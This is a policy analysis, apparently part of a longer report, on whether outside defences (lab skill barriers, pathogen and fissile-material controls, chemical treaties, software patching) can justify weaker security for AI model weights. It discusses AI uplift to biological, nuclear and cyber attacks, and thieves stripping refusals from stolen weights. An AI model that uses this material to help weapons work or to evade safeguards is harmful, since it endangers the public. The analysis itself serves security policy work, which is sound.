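Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing many times.

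Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that a lack of this kind of knowledge has held back weapons programmes more than a lack of technology. Her examples include the Soviet anthrax weapon. The Russian institute that designed it sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, but the factory took five years to produce the weapon. The factory's staff couldn't fill the gaps in what they knew until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. The staff also had to adapt the process to their own equipment and conditions.

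She expects instructions from AI to run into the same problem. A novice can't tell whether the instructions are right, and even correct ones need adapting to a particular laboratory. Some of the knowledge also belongs to a team rather than to any one member, and tends to disappear when the team splits up. The way secret programmes organise themselves to avoid detection also makes it harder for their staff to learn from each other.

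Stepnogorsk is good evidence about industrial production but weaker evidence about small groups, which may not need to produce on that scale. It also dates from long before people could send an AI model a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people use “tacit knowledge” to describe easy skills as well as hard ones. They estimate that someone can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They point out that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, so basic competence is not rare.

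The disagreement is mostly about which skills an attacker needs. Jia and her colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, say that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic skills. Nobody can safely test that claim in public. If it is right, the years it takes to gain expertise would protect us much less than the Soviet history suggests.

### A trial with 153 novices

The largest public experiment on whether models can teach these skills took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the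 internet.

Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used isn't known to cause disease. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to find the right materials in an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used an AI model.

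The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

The more detailed results looked better for the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

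Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimated that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. They put the probability of at least some improvement at about 86%.

A trial with nine successes can't rule out a large effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

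The trial was also easier than a real attack in important ways, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. But a real group could work longer hours, study at home and rely on its best member, so a developer can learn little about what a group could do from the average novice's results. If 20 novices each had the internet group's 6.6% chance of completing the core tasks without a model, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.934^20, or about 74%.

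### Was it the hands or the advice?

A natural explanation for the trial's result is that the models gave good instructions but the novices lacked the manual skill to carry them out. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, checked this explanation against participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models.

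In the DNA task, 60 people in the model group requested materials. Many requested several pieces of DNA, including some wrong ones, but the original paper counted 56 people as choosing correctly. Because only 12 finished the task, most seemed to have failed at the lab work. In their last attempt, however, 27 people used the wrong pieces, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose approach could have worked, 12 succeeded.

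The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% the original count implied. The 41% figure could overstate how well the others would have done with better advice, since people who got through the planning may also have been better at lab work. Even so, bad advice from the models clearly explains part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect that future trials could show more uplift.

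The trial shows that models from mid-2025 didn't turn most untrained people into competent virologists in eight weeks. A developer can't infer the same about a model stolen now, because nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of 2026 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

### Models that outscore virologists

Models already outscore specialists on written questions. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. Novices using models scored only 28%.

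If novices using a model do much worse than the model does alone, they are probably asking the wrong questions or ignoring right answers. This gap protects us only while people are bad at using models. It could shrink without any change to the weights, for example if software asked novices for details they had left out.

Newer tests are closer to daily laboratory work, and models do less well on them. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could make 149 changes that scientists had made to published protocols during real work. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 59.2%, and the other eight scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave models the records of real experiments and had them say what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria.

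These scores are less reassuring than they look. Reilly and colleagues graded the models against one laboratory's decisions, so a model could lose marks for a different but sensible decision. They also found that one-sentence hints were enough to show that the models had the relevant knowledge. Someone with training could supply those hints, which is one reason to expect skilled people to gain more from a model than novices do.

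According to War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, AI tools already beat experts at some biological design tasks and can help moderately skilled people do work that was beyond them. It also mentions five cases, recently made public by Anthropic, in which people hid their locations and sought Claude's help to enhance pathogens or toxins. These cases are evidence that people want such help, but they don't show how much people would gain from it. A team that already has laboratory skills doesn't face the obstacle that stopped most of the novices in the trial, so a developer can't use that trial to argue that a moderately resourced state would gain nothing from a stolen model.

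### Robots and laboratories for hire

An attacker could also have someone else do the work instead of learning the skill. Contract laboratories run experiments for customers, and cloud laboratories do so with robots that customers control remotely. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes a project in which GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reactions for a cloud laboratory in Boston. Robots carried out the reactions, and people mainly prepared and loaded the materials.

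The project made proteins without growing any living cells, which is a long way from producing a virus. Robots haven't replaced people in ordinary laboratories either. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders in which only 1% saw AI delivering value in the wet lab, where people handle biological samples. But laboratory services are getting easier to access. In March 2026, Ginkgo opened a commercial service that lets scientists describe an experiment in plain language and get a price immediately.

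Automation might help defenders. Nobody can stop a person from practising at home, but a company that runs a cloud laboratory sees the whole experiment and knows who is paying, so it can refuse the job. Automation could therefore turn hands-on skill, which nobody polices, into a point where misuse can be blocked, much like a DNA order. This would work only if laboratories checked both the customer and the experiment, and a developer shouldn't assume that they do.

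A thief who keeps the weights can wait for these services to improve. A model stolen in 2026 won't get better at biology by itself, but by 2030 its holder may be able to connect it to cheap robots and better design software. The difficulty of laboratory work today is therefore a poor guide to how well it will protect against misuse of a stolen copy in later years.

### Pathogens, equipment and the rest of the chain

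Limited access to dangerous pathogens is a barrier to building biological weapons. In the United States, laboratories must register with the federal government before holding any pathogen that is on an official list, and people who work with these pathogens need approval after an FBI background check. Olvera adds in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that suppliers often sell deliberately weakened samples.

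Attackers can avoid these controls by collecting pathogens that occur in nature, and may be able to make others from synthetic DNA. The controls also depend on laboratory staff being trustworthy. The FBI concluded that a scientist who worked with anthrax at an American army laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Few countries have a formal system for overseeing research that could also be used to cause harm. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (2026) counts fewer than 25. A developer could cite pathogen controls as a reason to lower weight security only for a model whose help depends on getting a guarded sample, and few general-purpose models are likely to be that limited.

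Experts disagree about how much equipment matters. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that access to technology isn't what limits weapons programmes, because the equipment also has civilian uses and is sold commercially. Olvera cites military research that lists access to equipment among the main limits on non-state groups. Both can be right, because buying a machine is easier than keeping it running in secret. A group in hiding can't safely call a technician when the machine breaks.

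That is a nuisance for the group, but a shop that sells ordinary equipment has no reason to refuse most customers. Export controls work better against states that rely on imports. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that they force a secret programme to combine parts from many sources, and those parts may not work together. She also wants the Biological Weapons Convention to include inspections, because even the threat of one can disrupt a programme. Fear of discovery led people in Iraq, the Soviet Union and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo to stop work temporarily or move equipment.

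Production and delivery add more steps that can fail. Olvera illustrates this with seven steps that each have a 50% chance of working, which gives less than a 1% chance that all of them work. On this view, improving a few steps won't help an unskilled attacker much.

By the same arithmetic, small improvements at each step multiply, so a model's uplift can be large even if an attack remains unlikely. If a model made each step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, as in the trial's pooled estimate for laboratory tasks, the chance of completing all seven would rise from 0.5^7, or 0.8%, to 0.7^7, or 8.2%. If it helped with only three steps, the chance would still rise to 2.1%. However, real steps aren't independent, and nobody has shown that models help this much with production or delivery.

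### Vaccines, detection and masks

Defences that work after a pathogen is released can't prevent an attack, but they can reduce the number of people it harms. Unlike most of the obstacles above, they don't depend on who stole the model or how the attacker got the materials, so a mask protects its wearer whether the virus came from a state or a cult.

RAND (2026) includes early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response among nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. It expects well-funded groups and states to get around controls on materials, but thinks higher costs or a greater chance of getting caught may discourage them. These three measures therefore have some value even against states that DNA screening barely constrains. They would do less to deter someone who doesn't mind getting caught.

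How much harm vaccines prevent depends on how quickly they are developed and distributed. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine about 11 months later. Vaccinating half of the world's population took roughly another year. CEPI, an international body that funds vaccine development, wants to have vaccines ready for authorisation within 100 days of identifying a new threat, but nobody has done this yet for a new pandemic virus.

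Suppose health authorities detect an outbreak when 100 people have caught it, and infections double every week. When the first doses arrived 100 days later, after about 14 doublings, there would be 1.6 million infections. If the authorities detected the outbreak four weeks later, there would be 26 million infections by the time the first doses arrived. Masks and other measures that slowed the doubling time to two weeks from the day of detection would cut the 1.6 million to about 13,000.

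Protective equipment can therefore do more than a vaccine in the first months, if people already have it. Many hospitals ran short of masks in the spring of 2020, when countries around the world tried to buy them at once. Stocks of existing vaccines can also help quickly if the attacker uses a known disease. War on the Rocks describes the ability to counter known viruses as the core of any defence against AI-enabled attacks, but defence against a new agent, the hardest case, would still depend on masks and fast vaccine development.

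A developer could use such defences to lower its estimate of the harm from an attack. But if an attack would otherwise kill a million people, a response that saves 90% of them still leaves 100,000 dead, far above the thousands of deaths that OpenAI counts as severe harm. The developer would also need to know how quickly authorities detect outbreaks in practice and how many masks are in storage. RAND warns that some of its nine measures will take years to build and several lose effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

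## Fissile material and chemical precursor controls

A stolen model might teach someone much of what it takes to make a biological weapon. A nuclear weapon also requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a model can't supply and governments control tightly. That makes nuclear weapons the best case for letting an outside defence lower the security a model needs. Governments control the ingredients of chemical weapons much more loosely, because industry uses many of the same chemicals.

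### The part that advice can't supply

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, counts material in "significant quantities". *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives the agency's definition as roughly the amount at which it can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, the amount is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, it is enough to contain 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235. Below that level, it needs more enrichment before it is much use in a bomb, so the threshold rises to 75 kg of uranium-235. These amounts are planning figures for inspectors rather than physical minimums, because they allow for losses in processing.

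Highly enriched uranium and plutonium are both very hard to make. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and separating it takes a plant full of fast-spinning centrifuges. Plutonium forms in reactors, and a separate plant has to extract it from the spent fuel. The Manhattan Project spent more than 80% of its roughly $2 billion on the sites that produced uranium and plutonium, and about 4% on Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs.

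Designing a nuclear bomb is easier than obtaining the fissile material for it. In 1964 an American weapons laboratory hired a few young physicists who knew nothing about weapons and asked them to design a bomb from public information. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. They never had to build it, so the exercise provides little evidence about manufacturing. But if a few physicists could get that far in the 1960s, a lack of design advice is probably not what has kept small groups from getting the bomb.

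Suppose a small group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting enough material, and a stolen model raises its chance of turning that material into a working bomb from 10% to 50%. Its overall chance rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000. For a state that already has the material, the same help adds 40 percentage points, 10,000 times the group's increase. These numbers are invented, but they show how much a stolen model's usefulness can depend on whether the thief can get the material. The group's small increase still matters if a bomb could kill 100,000 people.

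### How inspectors account for the material

IAEA safeguards are mostly bookkeeping. A plant's operator records all the nuclear material that arrives and leaves, and periodically measures what is there. If the plant starts with 100 kg, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg, it should hold 110 kg. If the operator finds only 109 kg, the missing kilogram is called "material unaccounted for". Inspectors check the records against their own measurements.

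Measurement error limits how much material accounting can reveal. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1% amounts to 80 kg, which is ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which can show that someone has moved material even when the measurements can't.

The IAEA also has to detect a diversion in time. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, it sets its deadlines by assuming that the state has already built its secret facilities, tested its processes and assembled every part of the bomb except the nuclear material. The deadline is therefore roughly the time the state would need to convert the diverted material for use in the bomb.

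The IAEA's detection deadlines are unusually reassuring for a developer, because the agency already assumes that preparation for a bomb is complete. A stolen model that helped with this preparation wouldn't undermine the deadlines, though a stolen model may make DNA screening easier to defeat. The exception is countries where the IAEA has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear activity. The agency may accept slower detection there, so a model that shortened the preparation would leave it less spare time.

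However, IAEA safeguards cover only selected facilities in China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and only specified items in India, Israel and Pakistan, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Nuclear-armed states hold most of the world's weapons-usable material, which includes more than 500 tonnes of plutonium. A significant quantity of plutonium is less than 0.002% of that. Each state's own guards, fences and staff vetting are mainly what keep the material from terrorists, and an AI company can't test any of them.

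### Thefts, seizures and radioactive sources

Trafficking records give some indirect evidence of how well those guards work. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* reports that countries told the agency of 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside regulatory control. Of these, 359 (nearly 8%) were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, and the intent was unclear in another 24%. The IAEA (2025) reports that three of 147 incidents in 2024 were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use.

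Very few of these cases involve material for a bomb. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* reports 290 cases of trafficking or malicious intent up to that year, of which 12 involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium. The largest publicly known seizures of highly enriched uranium were about 3 kg each and took place in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. A buyer would have needed about nine batches of that size to reach a significant quantity.

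Seizures show only what the authorities found, and a smuggler caught with a small sample may have had access to more. Transport is a particular weakness. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports that nearly 70% of thefts over the past decade happened in transit. Still, no terrorist or criminal group is known to have obtained a significant quantity of fissile material in about 80 years of nuclear weapons. Stolen weights stay useful indefinitely, so a defence with that record is worth much more than a DNA screening rule that hasn't fully taken effect. Fissile material controls could weaken if another nuclear-armed state collapsed, or if new technology, perhaps designed with AI, made enrichment much cheaper.

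Controls on other radioactive material are weaker because hospitals, factories and oil companies all use it. In 1987, scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, took a radiation source from an abandoned clinic and broke it open without knowing what it was, and four people died. A "dirty bomb", which scatters such material with ordinary explosives, would probably kill few people through radiation, but cleaning up a city centre could be very expensive. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so a dirty bomb could qualify. But the attack requires little expertise, so a model would add little to the danger. This is a better reason than the controls on radioactive sources for not raising weight security because of dirty bombs.

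### Why chemical controls are looser

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, it has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but for routine declarations and inspections it sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them.

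| Group | Examples | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons with almost no peaceful use | Sarin, mustard gas | A country may hold at most one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2: chemicals with limited commercial uses | Some direct precursors of weapons | Countries declare sites above set amounts; members may not trade these chemicals with non-members |
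| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Countries declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year |
| Outside the schedules | Chlorine | No routine declaration of the chemical |

A threshold of 30 tonnes makes sense for catching a government preparing for war, but it does much less against a terrorist group, which might need only a few kilograms. Several thousand sites are open to inspection, but the OPCW carries out only about 240 industrial inspections in a normal year. A determined user can also kill people with chlorine, which is not a scheduled chemical. The OPCW's investigators concluded that the Syrian air force dropped it on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Water companies and plastics makers use huge amounts of chlorine, so no government could guard it as closely as plutonium.

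The Australia Group began in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, and now has 42 member countries and the European Union. Members agree on lists of precursors, equipment and biological agents, and require a licence to export them. This can slow a state that needs imports to make weapons. But each member decides for itself which licences to grant, China and Russia aren't members, and export licences don't affect someone who buys from a supplier in the same country.

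National rules can fill some of that gap, if they last. A US programme required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against theft and attack, but Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo pursued chemical, biological and nuclear weapons under the same leaders and with the same funds. In the early 1990s it had about 10,000 followers in Japan and many more in Russia. Some estimates put its assets as high as $1 billion. It recruited scientists from good universities, including a chemist who led its nerve agent work and a virologist who led its biological work.

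Aum bought chemicals and equipment through front companies, and suppliers seem to have had little reason to refuse them. It built a plant to make about 70 tonnes of sarin, but the plant leaked and never worked as planned. The cult still made smaller amounts, and in June 1994 it released sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people. In March 1995, expecting a police raid, it hurriedly made an impure batch and released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and sending thousands to hospital.

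Aum's biological programme failed. The group tried repeatedly to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but no one is known to have fallen ill. Its anthrax was a strain that vets use as a vaccine, which doesn't cause the disease. Its nuclear effort also failed, and it never obtained fissile material. Aum looked for uranium on a sheep station it bought in Western Australia, and a senior member's notes from trips to Russia mention the price of a nuclear warhead.

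Controls on chemicals didn't prevent Aum's attacks. The group got its ingredients but struggled with production and delivery, and it killed far fewer people than it hoped to, despite its wealth and trained scientists. That could be read as reassuring, but a good model might have helped with production and delivery. For nuclear weapons, Aum lacked the material, and better advice would not have changed that. The comparison is imperfect because Aum put much more effort into sarin than into uranium.

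Aum did not face today's chemical controls either. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, and Japan passed a law against making sarin only after the Tokyo attack. Police had also been reluctant to investigate a registered religious organisation. A similar group would find it harder to buy ingredients now, but nobody has tested how much harder. A developer would need that evidence before using chemical controls to justify a lower security level for a model.

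Chemical weapons don't spread from person to person, so the harm they do is limited by how much the attacker makes and how well it disperses. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it also uses the results to judge a model's chemical capabilities. This may be a sensible use of testers' time, but a company that wanted to relax the security of its weights because of chemical controls would have to measure chemical uplift separately.

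### States that already have the material

Controls on fissile material do little to hold back a state that has its own enrichment plant. In June 2025, shortly before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran had roughly 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. A country in this position still has to enrich the uranium further and design and engineer a weapon, and a model might help with all of these. North Korea already has bombs and has kept IAEA inspectors out since 2009, but it might want help making its weapons smaller or more reliable.

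In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco, took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. The designs helped Pakistan build an enrichment plant, and the country tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Knowledge stolen from one company therefore helped four states, and stolen model weights could help several states in the same way if they were passed on.

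But the recipients didn't all benefit equally. Libya received centrifuge parts and a bomb design, yet it had made little progress when it gave up the programme in 2003. Pakistan had capable engineers and a government willing to pay for years of work. The network sold hardware as well as information, so its history doesn't show how much the information alone helped. It does suggest that a stolen model would help most where a state already has an industrial base. Unlike Khan's drawings, the model might also supply some of the engineering skill that Libya lacked.

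Export controls on centrifuge parts and other nuclear equipment can still slow such states, but they can't take back what a state already has. Like good DNA screening, fissile material controls could therefore support lowering the required security from SL3 to SL2 more easily than from SL4 to SL3, at least for a model whose only dangerous use was nuclear.

### Nuclear risk in the companies' frameworks

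None of the three main frameworks distinguishes between groups without material and states with it. Google puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in one category, recommends security level SL2+ for all of them, and doesn't say which it thinks are hard to defend against. Version 3.1 of its framework added a lower threshold for attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm. Many chemical and radiological attacks might fit this threshold, but the framework doesn't recommend a security level for it. Grouping the four threats together hides the differences between them, although this does little harm if biological threats would set the level anyway.

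The first version of OpenAI's framework, a beta, tracked all four threats together. OpenAI also recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear topics to probe a version of its o1 model that had no refusal training, according to the model's system card. In 2025, it instead made nuclear and radiological risk a "research category", which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as a group of capabilities that don't yet meet OpenAI's criteria for full tracking. OpenAI sets security controls in advance for biology but not for nuclear help, for which it says only that it would strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government.

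OpenAI's governance framework gives several reasons for treating nuclear threats differently. A bomb-maker needs fissile material and specialised equipment, as well as expertise, much of which is classified. OpenAI adds that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The need for material and equipment is the strongest of these reasons, because both are real barriers outside the model. A model might provide the expertise, so the scarcity of expertise today doesn't show that a stolen model is safe. The difficulty of studying the problem makes the risk uncertain, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

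OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework may change all of this. Constantin (2026) reported the rewrite in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Anthropic has also narrowed its thresholds. The safeguards it planned in 2024 and its 2025 threshold for helping moderately resourced state programmes both covered all four kinds of weapon. The two weapons thresholds in its current policy name only chemical and biological weapons. Another threshold covers models that automate research in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security, with energy and weapons development listed as examples. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for such models across the industry. A model that could do the work of a large nuclear engineering team might meet that threshold, but for now Anthropic tests only for automation of AI research.

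Anthropic still builds safeguards against nuclear misuse. In August 2025 it announced a classifier developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. In early tests the classifier was about 96% accurate at telling worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, such as questions about reactors or medicine. Anthropic had begun using it on conversations with Claude.

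The classifier is evidence that Anthropic and the government take nuclear help seriously, but it doesn't show that nuclear risk calls for stronger weight security. A classifier costs little compared with SL4, so it can be worth having even if it has only a tiny chance of preventing an attack. Like Anthropic's other classifiers, it also wouldn't prevent misuse of a stolen copy of the model.

The NNSA's part in the project matters more for weight security. Its experts have classified knowledge that an AI company lacks, and they had been testing Claude for nuclear risks since 2024. A developer that wants to leave nuclear capability out of its security decision could ask them to test the model with its refusals removed. The most dangerous thief would be a state that already has centrifuges, so the test should measure how much the model helps such a state, rather than a group with no uranium.

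## Patching and hardening against stolen cyber capabilities

A hacker with a stolen model needs only a target whose software has a flaw, not materials such as uranium or DNA. The main outside defence is therefore to remove flaws before anyone exploits them. Software makers release patches, which correct their code, and whoever runs the software then has to install them.

Once a hospital has patched a hole in its software, no attacker can use that hole, not even a foreign intelligence agency. A state can avoid DNA screening, however, by making its own DNA. Unlike DNA screening, good enough patching could therefore support lowering a model's security from SL4 to SL3, which mainly exposes the weights to theft by states.

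Optimists expect AI to improve patching so much that someone who steals a model will have little left to attack. A model that can find flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's developers, who could fix them before the model is stolen. Google reasoned along these lines when it stopped at SL2+ for cyber. But the argument works only if the fixes reach the victims' computers before the thief does, and so far AI has mostly sped up the search for flaws.

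### From finding a flaw to closing it

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it thought too dangerous to release publicly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by late May, and several partners were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before.

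Someone then has to check each finding and report it to the people who maintain the software. This is slow because models raise false alarms and a person has to reproduce the flaw. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse) but had manually reviewed only about 6,000 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). By convention, the finder keeps the details private for 90 days or until about 45 days after a patch appears, whichever comes first.

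Maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview finds. Many are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

Once the patch is released, users need to install it quickly, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook* describes a team that used AI to get from a published patch to a working attack in 51 minutes. Its author thinks an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that criminals and spies began to exploit in the third quarter of 2026. On average, the attacks began three days after the flaw became public, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026).

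Installing a patch is often the slowest step, though estimates of how long it takes vary widely. In a survey of 900 organisations by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, 9% said they fixed serious flaws within a day and 74% said within one to seven days (SC Media's *Most organizations that miss 24-hour patch window report breaches*). But Verizon's annual report on data breaches put the median at 43 days for flaws that attackers already exploit, up from 32 a year earlier, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Moody's, the credit rating agency, found a median of 87 days for such flaws and 107 days for others (Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Survey respondents may describe their policy rather than their practice, so the slower figures are probably a better guide. If attacks begin after three days and the typical organisation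 patches after 43, it is exposed for about 40 days.

### Where patching stalls

Some of the organisations that most need to patch are among the slowest. The security company Detectify found that its public-sector customers resolved 8.3% of their serious flaws within 90 days, compared with 46.2% for makers of consumer goods. Its chief executive told Help Net Security, in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026), that public bodies often have old systems they can't easily take offline. The security team may know what to change, but another department may own the machine.

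The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows how delays in patching can cause harm. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched about two months earlier, but many British hospitals hadn't installed the patch.

Industrial equipment is even harder to patch. The controllers in a power station or water works may run for decades, and the operator may be able to stop them only during planned maintenance. An update could also disrupt the process the controller runs, so engineers have to test it first. In 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated industrial control system attack built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

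Unmaintained software may have nobody to write a patch, because the company has closed or the volunteer has moved on. The code may still be running inside other products whose owners don't know it is there. Old flaws remain valuable to criminals. The security company TrendAI found that 70% of the attack tools buyers requested on underground markets between January 2023 and January 2026 targeted flaws more than two years old, and about 8% targeted flaws between 10 and 15 years old (IT Brew's *Old vulnerabilities continue to be a blind spot for organizations* (2026)).

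Hardening can protect a system that nobody can patch. Its owner can disconnect it from the internet, divide the network so that an intruder can't move far, require a second proof of identity at login and keep tested backups. The owner can do all this without knowing which flaw an attacker will use. These measures may not stop a capable attacker, but they limit the damage from a single mistake.

### What early access has achieved

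Anthropic's early-access programme, Project Glasswing, began on 7 April 2026. Its launch statement (Anthropic, 2026) named Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners. Their code is so widely used that one fix can protect many people. The aim was to give defenders a head start before attackers had an equally good model.

OpenAI restricts the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra for similar reasons. It trains the public version to refuse dangerous requests and gives only selected organisations the full functions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using the models best at exploiting flaws. In June OpenAI also announced Patch the Planet, a project with the security firm Trail of Bits to improve open-source software.

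Glasswing has found far more flaws than anyone has fixed. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. By 2 November its scan of open-source software had produced 37,966 findings of all severities, and its public ledger listed 217 as fixed, or about 0.6%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that the total had grown by nearly 12,000 since early September, and the number marked as fixed by only 15.

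The 0.6% makes the programme look worse than it is, because it includes flaws that maintainers hadn't been told about and so couldn't fix. Anthropic had reported about 5,100 distinct flaws in the ledger, and about 4% of those were fixed. The number of fixes is also uncertain, because in September Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while its ledger showed 202 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

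These counts also seem to leave out what the partners fixed in their own products. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using another Anthropic tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code, according to Anthropic. Automated defence works fairly well when the organisation that finds a flaw can also change the software, but badly when a company has to pass thousands of findings to unpaid outside maintainers.

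There is also some doubt about how many of the findings matter. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports by November and confirmed six as low severity. Of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The security expert Bruce Schneier suspects that something is wrong with Anthropic's data and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). If many findings are false or trivial, defenders have achieved less than Anthropic suggests, but a thief using the model would also find fewer flaws worth exploiting.

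### Why theft destroys the head start

Early access helps only while defenders have the model and attackers don't. Someone who steals the weights doesn't have to register, and can remove the model's refusals and search the same software as the defenders. Defenders have to check every finding, report it and wait for others to install the patch, while the thief needs only one flaw and can use it as soon as an exploit works.

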